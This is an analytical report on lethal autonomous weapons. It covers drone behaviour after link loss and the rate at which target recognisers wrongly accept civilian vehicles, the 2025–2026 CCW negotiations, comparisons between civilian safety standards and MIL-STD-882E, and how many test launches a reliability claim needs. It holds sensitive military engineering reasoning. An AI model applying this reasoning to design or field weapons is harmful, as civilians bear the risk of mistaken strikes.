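These limits work because mistakes accumulate as the recogniser examines more non-targets. If it examines N non-targets and wrongly accepts a share f of them, the expected number of wrong acceptances is N × f. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the same software would wrongly accept an average of 1.92 vehicles if it examined 96 civilian vehicles, and 19.2 if it examined 960.

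N depends mainly on the size of the area searched. Suppose there are three civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The two submunitions of a BONUS shell search 0.032 square kilometres and would wrongly accept a civilian vehicle as a target about once in 500 shells. The tank formation had scattered into a circle of 314 square kilometres. Drones that searched the whole circle would examine about 940 civilian vehicles and wrongly accept about 19.

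A loitering munition with one warhead can make only one wrong strike, but the longer it searches, the more likely that strike becomes. For example, a drone without a link might be searching for tanks that have already left, and passing two civilian vehicles a minute. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per vehicle, the chance that it has attacked one of them is 33 per cent after ten minutes and 91 per cent after an hour. A long search in the wrong place nearly always ends in a wrong strike, because the drone keeps looking until it mistakes something for a tank.

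A reusable drone with eight missiles also needs a limit on how many attacks it can make without contact. A commander who allows one per flight gives up seven possible hits, but a software fault can then cause only one wrong strike before the drone returns, instead of eight.

Restricting the weapon to a distinctive type of target, such as radars, lowers both N and f.

Every limit also lets some of the enemy escape, and without a link the commander cannot adjust it when the situation changes.

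The weapon must also be able to detect when it has reached a limit. A clock is enough to enforce a time limit, but enforcing an area limit requires the weapon's position, and an army that jams the control link may jam satellite navigation too. A drone that cannot determine its position cannot confirm that it is inside its area, so under the directive's rule it should end the engagement. The safer designs therefore combine an area limit with a time limit short enough that the drone cannot stray far.

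### What the United Nations expert group asks for

Governments have discussed similar limits in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's December draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for states to ensure that the people responsible for using a lethal autonomous weapon can anticipate and control its effects. One way is to limit what types of target the weapon can engage on its own, for how long, over what area and how many times.

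The draft would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, so a drone that had lost its link would not be allowed to widen its search area because it had found nothing. It would also require that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. After a link failure, only the built-in mechanism helps, because the operator can no longer send the drone a command to switch off.

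The group adopted its final report in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. It also describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on targets, time and area among the deletions, but this is at most weak evidence that they survived in their earlier form.

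Removing design and development matters especially for link-loss behaviour. A commander can set a time limit only if the engineers built the weapon to accept one, and they have mostly decided how it reacts to jamming before it reaches the troops.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, causing loss of life, without its human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this phrase broadens the scope considerably. The American definition depends instead on intended use. On a literal reading of the report's wording, a drone that can search for new targets after losing its link is an autonomous weapon on every flight, even when the link holds and a person chooses the target. This reading avoids having to prove what an army intended, but a government may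 reply that it never switches the function on.

The text is not legally binding. Türkiye told the group it could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Two more years in Geneva

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

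The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States and Russia say existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already requires distinguishing civilians and taking precautions when a drone has lost its link, but it does not specify how long the drone may search. Supporters of a treaty want agreed answers to such questions.

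The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, A News reports.

Campaigners object that the weapons are spreading faster than the talks are advancing. They can point to Sudan, where drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure does not separate them from manually flown drones, so it is weaker evidence of harm from autonomy than from drones in general.

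The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. The 163 states that voted in October for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. The United States and Russia would probably not join, so how their weapons behave under jamming would still depend on national rules such as Directive 3000.09.

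## Why combat requirements differ from those of civilian robots

Unlike many civilian safety standards, Directive 3000.09 gives no number for the "acceptable" levels at which it requires failures to stay. Weapons designers could in principle adopt the civilian numbers, and the arguments against doing so are much stronger for some kinds of failure than for others.

### What civilian standards require

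ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), known as ISO 10218, is the current standard for factory arms. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. It does not cover military, medical or airborne robots.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the main safety functions. Every installation needs an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a device such as a light barrier triggers when somebody comes too close. It also needs a reduced-speed setting that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second. Robots that work without a fence must keep the force and pressure of any contact below set limits.

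A stop function can itself fail, so the protective stop must by default reach safety integrity level (SIL) 2. These levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the bands as they appear in the matching standard for the process industry:

| Level | Failures each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour |
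|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 in a billion |

The first column of rates is for equipment that rarely has to act, and the second is for equipment that works all the time. One option for a robot's safety functions is a limit of 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*.

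The right level of reliability depends on how often the function has to act. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a gas drum with a valve that must open when the pressure gets too high. If that happens twice a year, the valve system is allowed to fail 5 times in 1,000. If it happens 20 times a year, the limit drops to 5 in 10,000, because otherwise the plant would have ten times as many accidents.

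The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

ISO 26262 (2018), one of two standards that cover cars, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. For the strictest grade, the target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours.

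A car can also crash with nothing broken, for example because its camera software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases. It sets no general failure rate, but it requires developers to search for situations the software handles wrongly and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the civilian standard closest to target recognition, because target recognition software can also mistake a tractor for a tank with nothing broken.

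The best-known limits on failure rates are those for airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* bases the permitted frequency of a failure on its effect. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. One that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion. No single failure may cause such a catastrophic accident, and several failures with a common cause count as one.

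According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the billion-hour figure comes from a target of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion hours. The FAA uses these numbers to supplement engineering judgement and generally does not grant approval based on a calculation alone.

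### An American weapon-safety standard without a pass mark

American weapon programmes follow a different kind of standard. The current edition is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), better known as *MIL-STD-882E* with Change 1. Programmes must eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the risk from the rest, but no failure rate automatically disqualifies a weapon.

Engineers rate each hazard for severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and for probability, from frequent to improbable. A table combines the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. The greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it: the service's top procurement official for a high risk, the executive in charge of a group of programmes for a serious one, and the programme's own manager for a medium or low one. One U.S. Air Force procurement centre keeps a database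 of the high and serious risks that officials have accepted.

If a drone's warhead could explode while soldiers are loading it, the hazard is catastrophic because it could kill someone. If the chance of this happening is one in 100,000 over the life of a drone, its probability is "remote" and the risk is serious. If engineers reduce the chance to below one in a million, it becomes "improbable" and the risk is medium.

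These boundaries are suggestions, and the "remote" band runs from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Explosion risks of one in 2,000 and one in 900,000 per drone therefore get the same rating. In a stock of 4,350 drones, the size of Germany's planned order from Helsing, the first risk means about two explosions and the second means about a 0.5 per cent chance of even one. The one-in-a-million boundary came from munitions specialists, who considered it practically unreachable.

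The airliner and military limits are hard to rank by strictness because the first is set per flight hour and the second per item. An airliner with a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours has a one in 10,000 chance of such a failure over a 100,000-hour life. A drone that just meets the "improbable" limit has a one in a million chance over its life, which is 100 times lower. But if the drone flies only once, for 40 minutes, and all of its risk falls in that flight, its risk per hour is 1,500 times the airliner's.

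### Five premises and five machines

The case for treating weapons differently rests on five premises about civilian robots: they can usually stop safely, no enemy looks for their weaknesses, they never harm people on purpose, little is lost if they do nothing, and they accumulate operating hours because their owners reuse them. The table compares each premise with three civilian machines and two weapons. The one-way drone is an expendable attack drone of the HX-2 type.

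| Premise | Factory arm | Robotaxi | Surgical robot | Missile-defence gun | One-way drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop safely | Yes | Usually, but not on a railway crossing | Only for a short time in mid-operation | Not during an attack | Only before launch |
| No enemy | Yes, apart from hackers | Yes, apart from hackers and vandals | Yes, apart from hackers | No | No |
| Harm is never the purpose | Yes | Yes | It cuts the patient for the patient's own benefit | Yes, when it fires at missiles | No |
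| Doing nothing costs little | Lost production | A late passenger | Yes before the operation, no during it | No, during an attack | Depends on the target |
| Gathers operating hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many on watch, few in real engagements | Hardly any |

The ability to stop safely does not separate civilian robots from combat ones. An airliner cannot stop in the air any more than a drone can, and passenger aircraft have the strictest limit on failures of all. If a machine has no safe way to stop, designers have to prevent more of its failures, usually with backup systems. The lack of a safe stop is therefore a reason for a different design and, if anything, a stricter limit.

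The premise about an enemy is much better supported, and civilian standards partly depend on it. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards and risks, but otherwise sets no requirements against it and refers them to separate security standards. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that a safety assessment must consider. A failure rate of one in a billion is meaningful only if failures happen by chance. If an enemy finds a radio signal that crashes a drone, the drone fails whenever the enemy transmits. Hall describes a worse case, where a cyber attack lets the enemy take control of an autonomous weapon. An army cannot solve this by accepting a higher failure rate, because the rate then depends on the enemy, so it needs security measures that a factory can mostly do without.

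Weapons differ most clearly from civilian machines in their purpose. A safety standard that forbade all injury would prevent an armed drone from doing its job. MIL-STD-882 avoids this problem by counting death and injury as a mishap only when they are unintentional. Killing the crew of a tank that an operator lawfully selected is therefore not a mishap, but unintentionally killing anyone else, such as a family in a car, still is.

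How much is lost when a robot does nothing depends more on the situation than on the robot. A surgical team can postpone an operation if the robot fails its morning check, but once the patient is bleeding, someone has to finish. If a drone holds fire against a tank that is about to shell a platoon, several people may die. If the tank is parked in a depot and will still be there tomorrow, holding fire means losing one drone at most.

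An army that expects to lose each drone after one flight can tolerate more failures per flight on cost grounds. But because each drone flies only once, the army has little experience of how its drones fail, which is a reason for more caution about the people they might kill.

### Three meanings of a lower standard

"Weapons can have lower standards" could mean allowing them to fail at their task more often, endanger their own troops more, or endanger civilians more. Official tables can fail to separate these risks. US Army risk tables have put mission failure, deaths and unacceptable collateral damage in a single "catastrophic" category.

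There is good reason to accept lower mission reliability in combat weapons than in civilian robots. The AIM-9X missile failed in 21 per cent of its scored test launches. A civilian protective function that failed that often would not reach even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, but the missile was still useful because a pilot can often fire a second one. Similarly, a commander can send several expendable drones in case some fail.

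The missile-defence gun is an exception. Like the valve on the gas drum, it is needed only in a rare event, but must then work. Suppose it fails against one missile in ten. A ship that faces one missile during a deployment can expect 0.1 hits, and a ship that faces 20 can expect 2. To bring that back to 0.1, the gun could fail against no more than one missile in 200. By the reasoning of the civilian standards, the gun must therefore be more reliable in war than in peace.

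The case for exposing one's own troops to greater risk is weaker, and the armed forces mostly reject it. They buy weapons that may fail at their task a third of the time, but they evidently do not accept frequent accidental explosions in transport. Their fuze standard allows only one fuze in a million to arm or explode too early.

In wartime, an army can still have reason to accept more risk to its soldiers from a weapon, because the weapon also protects them. Suppose a new drone kills one of its own side in every 10,000 launches but saves one soldier in every 100 launches, and an army launches 5,000 a year. On average, the drone would kill 0.5 soldiers a year and save 50. If correcting the fault would take a year, the army should use the drone meanwhile, even if it has overestimated the benefit tenfold. If the correction would take a week, waiting would lead to about one more death that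 week, but the correction would then prevent half a death a year. The delay would therefore be justified if the army expects to use the drone for more than two years.

This reasoning works best when the soldiers who bear the risk also get the benefit, but often they don't. In 2003 the Patriot crew thought it was defending itself when it shot down the Tornado, killing two British airmen.

The differences between combat and civilian use give little reason to accept a lower standard of protection for civilians. Enemy jamming makes wrong strikes harder to prevent, but the people living near the target did not cause it. A drone's purpose of killing soldiers does not justify killing more bystanders by mistake, and bystanders gain nothing from the drone's low price. The military disadvantage of holding fire counts when lawyers judge proportionality, but it does not excuse skipping precautions or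 striking a target whose status is in doubt.

The strongest exception is a weapon that protects the same civilians it endangers. Suppose ten missiles are heading for a town, and each would kill five people. A gun stops eight of them, and falling debris kills one person for every 20 missiles it fires at. The gun would save 40 people and kill 0.5 on average. The townspeople would probably want it even if it fell far short of civilian safety standards. A drone attacking a tank also endangers the people who live nearby, but it seldom protects them.

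Military and civilian systems also differ in who accepts the risk. A regulator that neither sells nor flies airliners decides whether an airliner is safe enough. Under MIL-STD-882, officials of the department that wants the weapon accept its risk, and a representative of the weapon's future users must agree if the risk is high or serious. The process therefore includes someone who speaks for soldiers but no one who speaks for foreign civilians, although lawyers must also review each new weapon.

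### The case for a stricter standard

Some people conclude the opposite, that weapons need stricter standards than civilian robots. A factory arm can usually kill only one person, whereas a warhead can kill everyone on a bus, and a shared software fault can repeat the mistake across a whole stock of drones. Hall adds that weapons could escalate a conflict unintentionally. If one attacks the wrong ship or aircraft, another country may retaliate, and a single malfunction could kill more people than any airliner crash.

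The FAA's logic supports this view, because it requires failures to be rarer when their outcomes are worse. Its safety assessments count two deaths as enough to make a failure catastrophic, so a mistaken strike on a family car would qualify. Existing severity scales also don't distinguish between the worst outcomes. MIL-STD-882, for example, gives the same top rating to a hazard that could kill one person and one that could start a war.

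However, nobody could apply the airliner figure literally. If all 4,350 drones in the German order flew for 40 minutes each, they would log 2,900 hours in total. At one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the chance that any of them ever killed two bystanders by mistake could be no more than about 3 in a million. No existing recogniser comes close to that in a place with civilian traffic, so the rule would amount to a ban.

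Those who oppose a ban reply that withholding a weapon also leads to deaths, including those of civilians. Wood argues that the useful comparison is with soldiers using the weapons they already have. Suppose an army without drones would use artillery instead. If an artillery attack kills 0.2 bystanders on average and a drone attack 0.05, then over 1,000 attacks the drones would kill 150 fewer bystanders. Those 150 people would die if a strict standard kept the drones out of service for that time. But the drones would kill more bystanders than the artillery if they were so cheap and easy to use that the army attacked more than four times as often.

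Escalation is harder to include in such a calculation because nobody can measure its probability, so each side can choose a number that suits its argument. If a mistaken engagement has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100,000 people, escalation adds an average of 10 deaths per mistaken engagement. If the chance is one in a million, it adds 0.1.

The risk that a wrong strike will widen a conflict depends heavily on the setting. During a full-scale war, one more wrong strike between the two armies is unlikely to widen the conflict much. In a tense peace, a warship that shoots down another country's aircraft may start a war. It would therefore make sense to set the limit for each use of a weapon rather than for each type. The same drone could meet the requirement for open country near a front line and fail the one for a border town in peacetime. This also weakens the argument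 about withheld weapons, because an army can use a new drone where few civilians live while its developers improve the recogniser.

### Millions of miles and a few dozen launches

Robotaxis show how much evidence a reusable machine can provide. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It says they were in 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have been on those miles, a reduction of 95 per cent. That works out at about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 3 is only about 9.

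Waymo had 183 crashes with any injury, 82 per cent fewer than the expected total of about 1,024. This reduction is less certain because it depends on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, a national estimate that may not fit its cities. It does not correct for unreported crashes with serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage there.

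The company published these results itself, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles over an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. It finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure varies widely between cities, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

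IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other robotaxi companies. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but neither publishes its mileage, so their records have the same gap as the Altius drone's. American companies must report crashes but not miles. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Weapon programmes have far less operating data than civilian robot programmes. Press reports that give flight numbers for the HX-2 drone add up to 63 flights in Germany, Kenya, Lithuania and Ukraine, and the AIM-9X missile had 19 scored launches. In an earlier update, Waymo reported that its fleet drove over 4 million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours a week. The fleet would take about two and a half hours to match the 2,900 hours that the entire German order of drones could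 fly before it was used up.

Robotaxi results can also be compared with human driving, because police forces record human crashes and researchers can estimate how far people drive. The IIHS comparison used 222 billion miles of human driving. No similar public record shows how often soldiers with conventional weapons attack the wrong target, so even a well-measured error rate for a drone could not be compared with a human one.

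A semi-autonomous weapon that needs an operator's approval has more in common with driver assistance than with Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars drive without supervision under set conditions, while driver assistance requires a person to stay alert as software does most of the driving. Waymo's record therefore does not show that semi-autonomous weapons will be safe. IIHS warns that drivers lose focus because supervising driver assistance is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much, as the Patriot crews did.

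Armed forces can collect some of the missing hours without firing anything. The AIM-9X programme carried unfired missiles under aircraft. An army could similarly mount a drone's camera and recognition software on a reusable aircraft, fly it over ordinary roads and count how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. A month of such flights could cover more vehicles than all the live launches in a programme. The flights would provide good evidence about false alarms on those roads and in that weather, but little about a winter battlefield with decoys, and none about whether the launcher, terminal guidance and warhead work together.

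## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Flying a drone's camera over ordinary roads is cheap enough to do thousands of times, but each launch uses up a drone. Testers therefore need to know the smallest number of launches that would support a claim such as "fails less than one time in a hundred".

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is tiny and the weapon gets through all n trials anyway, its true failure rate is probably below p. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of being fooled by luck, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means here:

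(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the weapon needs 299 trials without a failure. For small rates, the number of trials is close to 3 ÷ p. The costs below assume about €61,500 per drone, the price in Germany's HX-2 order.

| Failure rate is below | Trials needed, with no failure | Cost in drones |
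|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | €0.9 million |
| 10% | 29 | €1.8 million |
| 5% | 59 | €3.6 million |
| 1% | 299 | €18.4 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | €184 million |

Proving the last claim would use up more than two thirds of the 4,350 drones in the order. The HX-2's 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster support only the claim that it misses less than about 16 per cent of the time under those conditions. (The interval of 80 to 100 per cent given earlier is slightly wider because it splits the 5 per cent risk between errors in both directions.)

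The rule also makes it hard for good weapons to pass. A drone that fails on average once in 200 launches has half the failure rate that the 1 per cent claim allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 launches without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they plan for it in advance, but they then need 473 launches. To be likely to pass at the first attempt, a weapon needs a failure rate far below 1 per cent.

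For the rarest failures, nobody can test the whole device often enough. Showing that a fuze arms too early less than once in a million times would take about three million trials. If the fuze has two independent safety features, testers can instead show that each fails less than once in 1,000 times and multiply the two rates. This takes about 6,000 trials in all, but those trials do not show that the features are independent.

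### Trials that resemble the war

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If all 299 launches take place on a dry range in June, the result applies only to those conditions. The launches also need to cover different production batches and crews, because 299 drones from one good batch could all lack a fault that is common in the next.

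A drone that has to work in summer and winter, by day and night, and with and without jamming faces eight combinations of conditions. Proving a failure rate below 1 per cent in each one takes 2,392 launches. If testers spread 299 launches evenly over the eight, each gets about 37, which is enough to show only that the failure rate in that combination is below 8 per cent. Testers with a small budget should therefore run more launches in the conditions they expect to be both common and difficult.

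The choice of trial also depends on the error being measured. Launches measure mission reliability. The false-alarm rate can be measured without launches, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many non-targets the recogniser has examined. The recogniser would have to reject 1,497 civilian vehicles in a row to show that it accepts fewer than 0.2 per cent of them, the rate at the stricter setting in the invented case.

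### Simulation, captive flights and recordings

Captive flights, in which the weapon or its sensor stays attached to an aircraft, may carry the recogniser over 1,497 civilian vehicles in an afternoon. These have to be different vehicles, because fifty passes over one lorry are not fifty independent trials. The aircraft may also fly higher than the drone would, which changes the sensor's viewing angle, and captive flights do not test the launch, the dive or the warhead.

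Recorded data let testers run two versions of the software on exactly the same images, so any difference in the results comes from the software. But the images don't change with the software's decisions. If the new version would have turned the drone left, the images still show the view from the original flight path. Recordings also become less useful with repeated use, because developers who keep correcting the software until it passes have in effect trained it on the test. A separate set of recordings avoids this problem as long as the developers never see it.

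Simulation can cover situations too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner crossing the line of fire. If none of the AIM-9X programme's 20,000 simulated runs had failed, they would have supported a failure rate below 0.015 per cent, but only for the simulated missile. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulation leaves out a fault that makes one real flight in 50 fail. The real missile's expected failure rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent, however many simulated runs succeed. If the fault exists, twenty real launches would have only a one in three chance of exposing it.

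DOT&E therefore wants programmes to use digital models early, when faults are cheaper to repair, and to validate and update those models with live data. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, recommended that the Pentagon revise its test policies to require repeated rounds of testing, including with digital twins, which are computer models kept up to date with data from the real system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

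### When old results expire

A test result applies to the version of the software that was tested. A small correction to the navigation code may leave the rest of the weapon unchanged, but retraining a recogniser can change its response to every vehicle. If developers updated the software every month and proved the 1 per cent claim again each time, they would use 3,588 drones a year.

Software engineers rely on regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that an update has not broken anything that used to work. Most can run automatically on recordings and simulations. They usually catch old faults that come back, but often miss new kinds of fault because nobody has written tests for those yet.

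Test results can also become outdated even if the software hasn't changed. Three hundred perfect flights through last year's jamming are weak evidence of reliability once the enemy has a new jammer, which the designers may not know about.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but it does not define sufficient confidence as a percentage or a number of trials. After the first operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work whenever the weapon is changed. They must also look for new operating states. For example, an update might let a drone go from "link lost" to "searching" when it could not before. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can then order tests of the new behaviour or of the whole weapon.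 The armed services must keep monitoring the weapon and its surroundings for changes that call for more tests.

AI-enabled weapons must also pass a test of how quickly developers can reprogram them with new data. Fast reprogramming helps an army correct a dangerous fault or counter a new jammer within days.

An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The comparison is with the version that officials approved, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a new review by making many small changes, as long as someone tracks their combined effect. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still meet the testing rules.

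The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases but, on a plain reading, cannot waive the tests. However, the senior reviewers check that the tests took place, so a waiver also removes that check.

It is unclear how often officials have applied these rules. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Either no programme had met the criteria for review or those that did had received waivers. In January 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, pointed out to Breaking Defense that the 2023 text exempts supervised weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles, and that almost any weapon on a robot in enemy territory could count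 as defending that robot.

### The American test office

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) covers the AARGM-ER, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars. It is semi-autonomous under the directive if the crew selects the radar. FlightGlobal reports that the missile was tested three times in the 2025 fiscal year against simulated air defences at China Lake, California, and only one test succeeded. The missile had performance problems in the other two, and in one of them the range's safety staff terminated it after release.

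One success in three tests is compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. Development tests are also supposed to expose faults, so the result is a better reason to run more tests than to judge the missile. The schedule is more worrying, because DOT&E did not expect operational tests to begin until after the missile had reached initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can use it, planned for early in the 2027 fiscal year. According to the report, the missile's range and advanced functions also exceed what most test ranges can accommodate. Even with enough money for launches, testers may therefore be unable to try the missile as a pilot would use it.

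The GBU-57, a much larger weapon, left the office's oversight list after a short combat record with no failures. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped 14 of these 30,000-pound guided bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, all of them guided accurately and functioned as intended. By the zero-failure rule, 14 successes alone show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent. These successes have the advantage of coming from a real attack on the kind of target the bomb was built for, and the office also had results from earlier tests.

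Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after failures that included the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by more than half, citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the office then planned to oversee operational testing for 152 programmes, down from 251 a year earlier. The army's new rifle is among the weapons it no longer oversees.

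GAO later found that the loss of staff, limited workspace and reorganisation had weakened DOT&E and affected its oversight of 173 programmes, according to a summary by Legis1. The armed services still run their own tests, so fewer staff at DOT&E need not mean fewer test launches, but the Pentagon loses independent assessment by people who are not trying to buy the weapon. The directive also relies on DOT&E to set standards for operational testing and to order new tests after changes, so each programme requires more work when its software changes every month.

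Even before the cuts, testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against new technologies such as AI, according to the office's previous annual report, which Bertuca (2025) describes in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 lists several manuals that the office expected to publish by early in the 2025 fiscal year, including one on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

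### Better than a person

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that governments should ask for "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control", which nobody has defined. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Separately, tests would have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people could in similar circumstances.

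She illustrates human error with two American mistakes. In 1994 two fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had to identify a moving target under time pressure, and a good enough machine might do better. In 1999 a strike meant for a Yugoslav warehouse hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the coordinates were wrong. A more accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy, since it would have used the same coordinates.

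Cummings thinks some weapons already meet her standard, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, which finds a fixed, well-mapped building more reliably than a pilot would. In 2019 she wrote that machine-learning recognisers did not meet the standard for moving targets and would not soon. If they ever did, she thinks armies would be obliged to use them. She would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces, and end American manufacturers' legal protection against liability for battlefield accidents.

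Cummings is right in principle to compare the software with people, but the comparison takes a lot of data. Suppose people mistake 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets and a recogniser mistakes 1 per cent. A standard test would need about 2,300 vehicles for the people and another 2,300 for the software to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference. Captive flights could supply them for ordinary roads. The harder problem, as Cummings concedes, is that engineers do not know how to predict when a recogniser will fail in new conditions. Until they do, her standard would prevent the use of autonomous weapons against most moving targets. For those targets, the effect would be much the same as a ban, which she opposes.

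### Counting the cost of delay

A certification rule based on the harm a weapon may do can easily leave out the harm it would have prevented. By contrast, Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons requires officials who review requests for them to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. A Pentagon task force, JIATF-401, will keep a common store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all weapon safety reviews of counter-drone systems, which could save each service from repeating the same analysis. Hegseth also asks for a single approval process that would let tested systems begin operating within days or weeks instead of months.

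The corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Most of the corrections concern which lawyers handle legal reviews. The corrections also remove a line about how those lawyers would help coordinate a review before fielding.

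Recording the risks of delay is sensible, because a reviewer who considers only accidents will always ask for one more test. But it can also push officials toward approval, since an official who refuses has to report the refusal as a risk, while the harm from a hasty approval may come to light only after an accident. The record would be more useful if it also listed what the missing tests could have shown.

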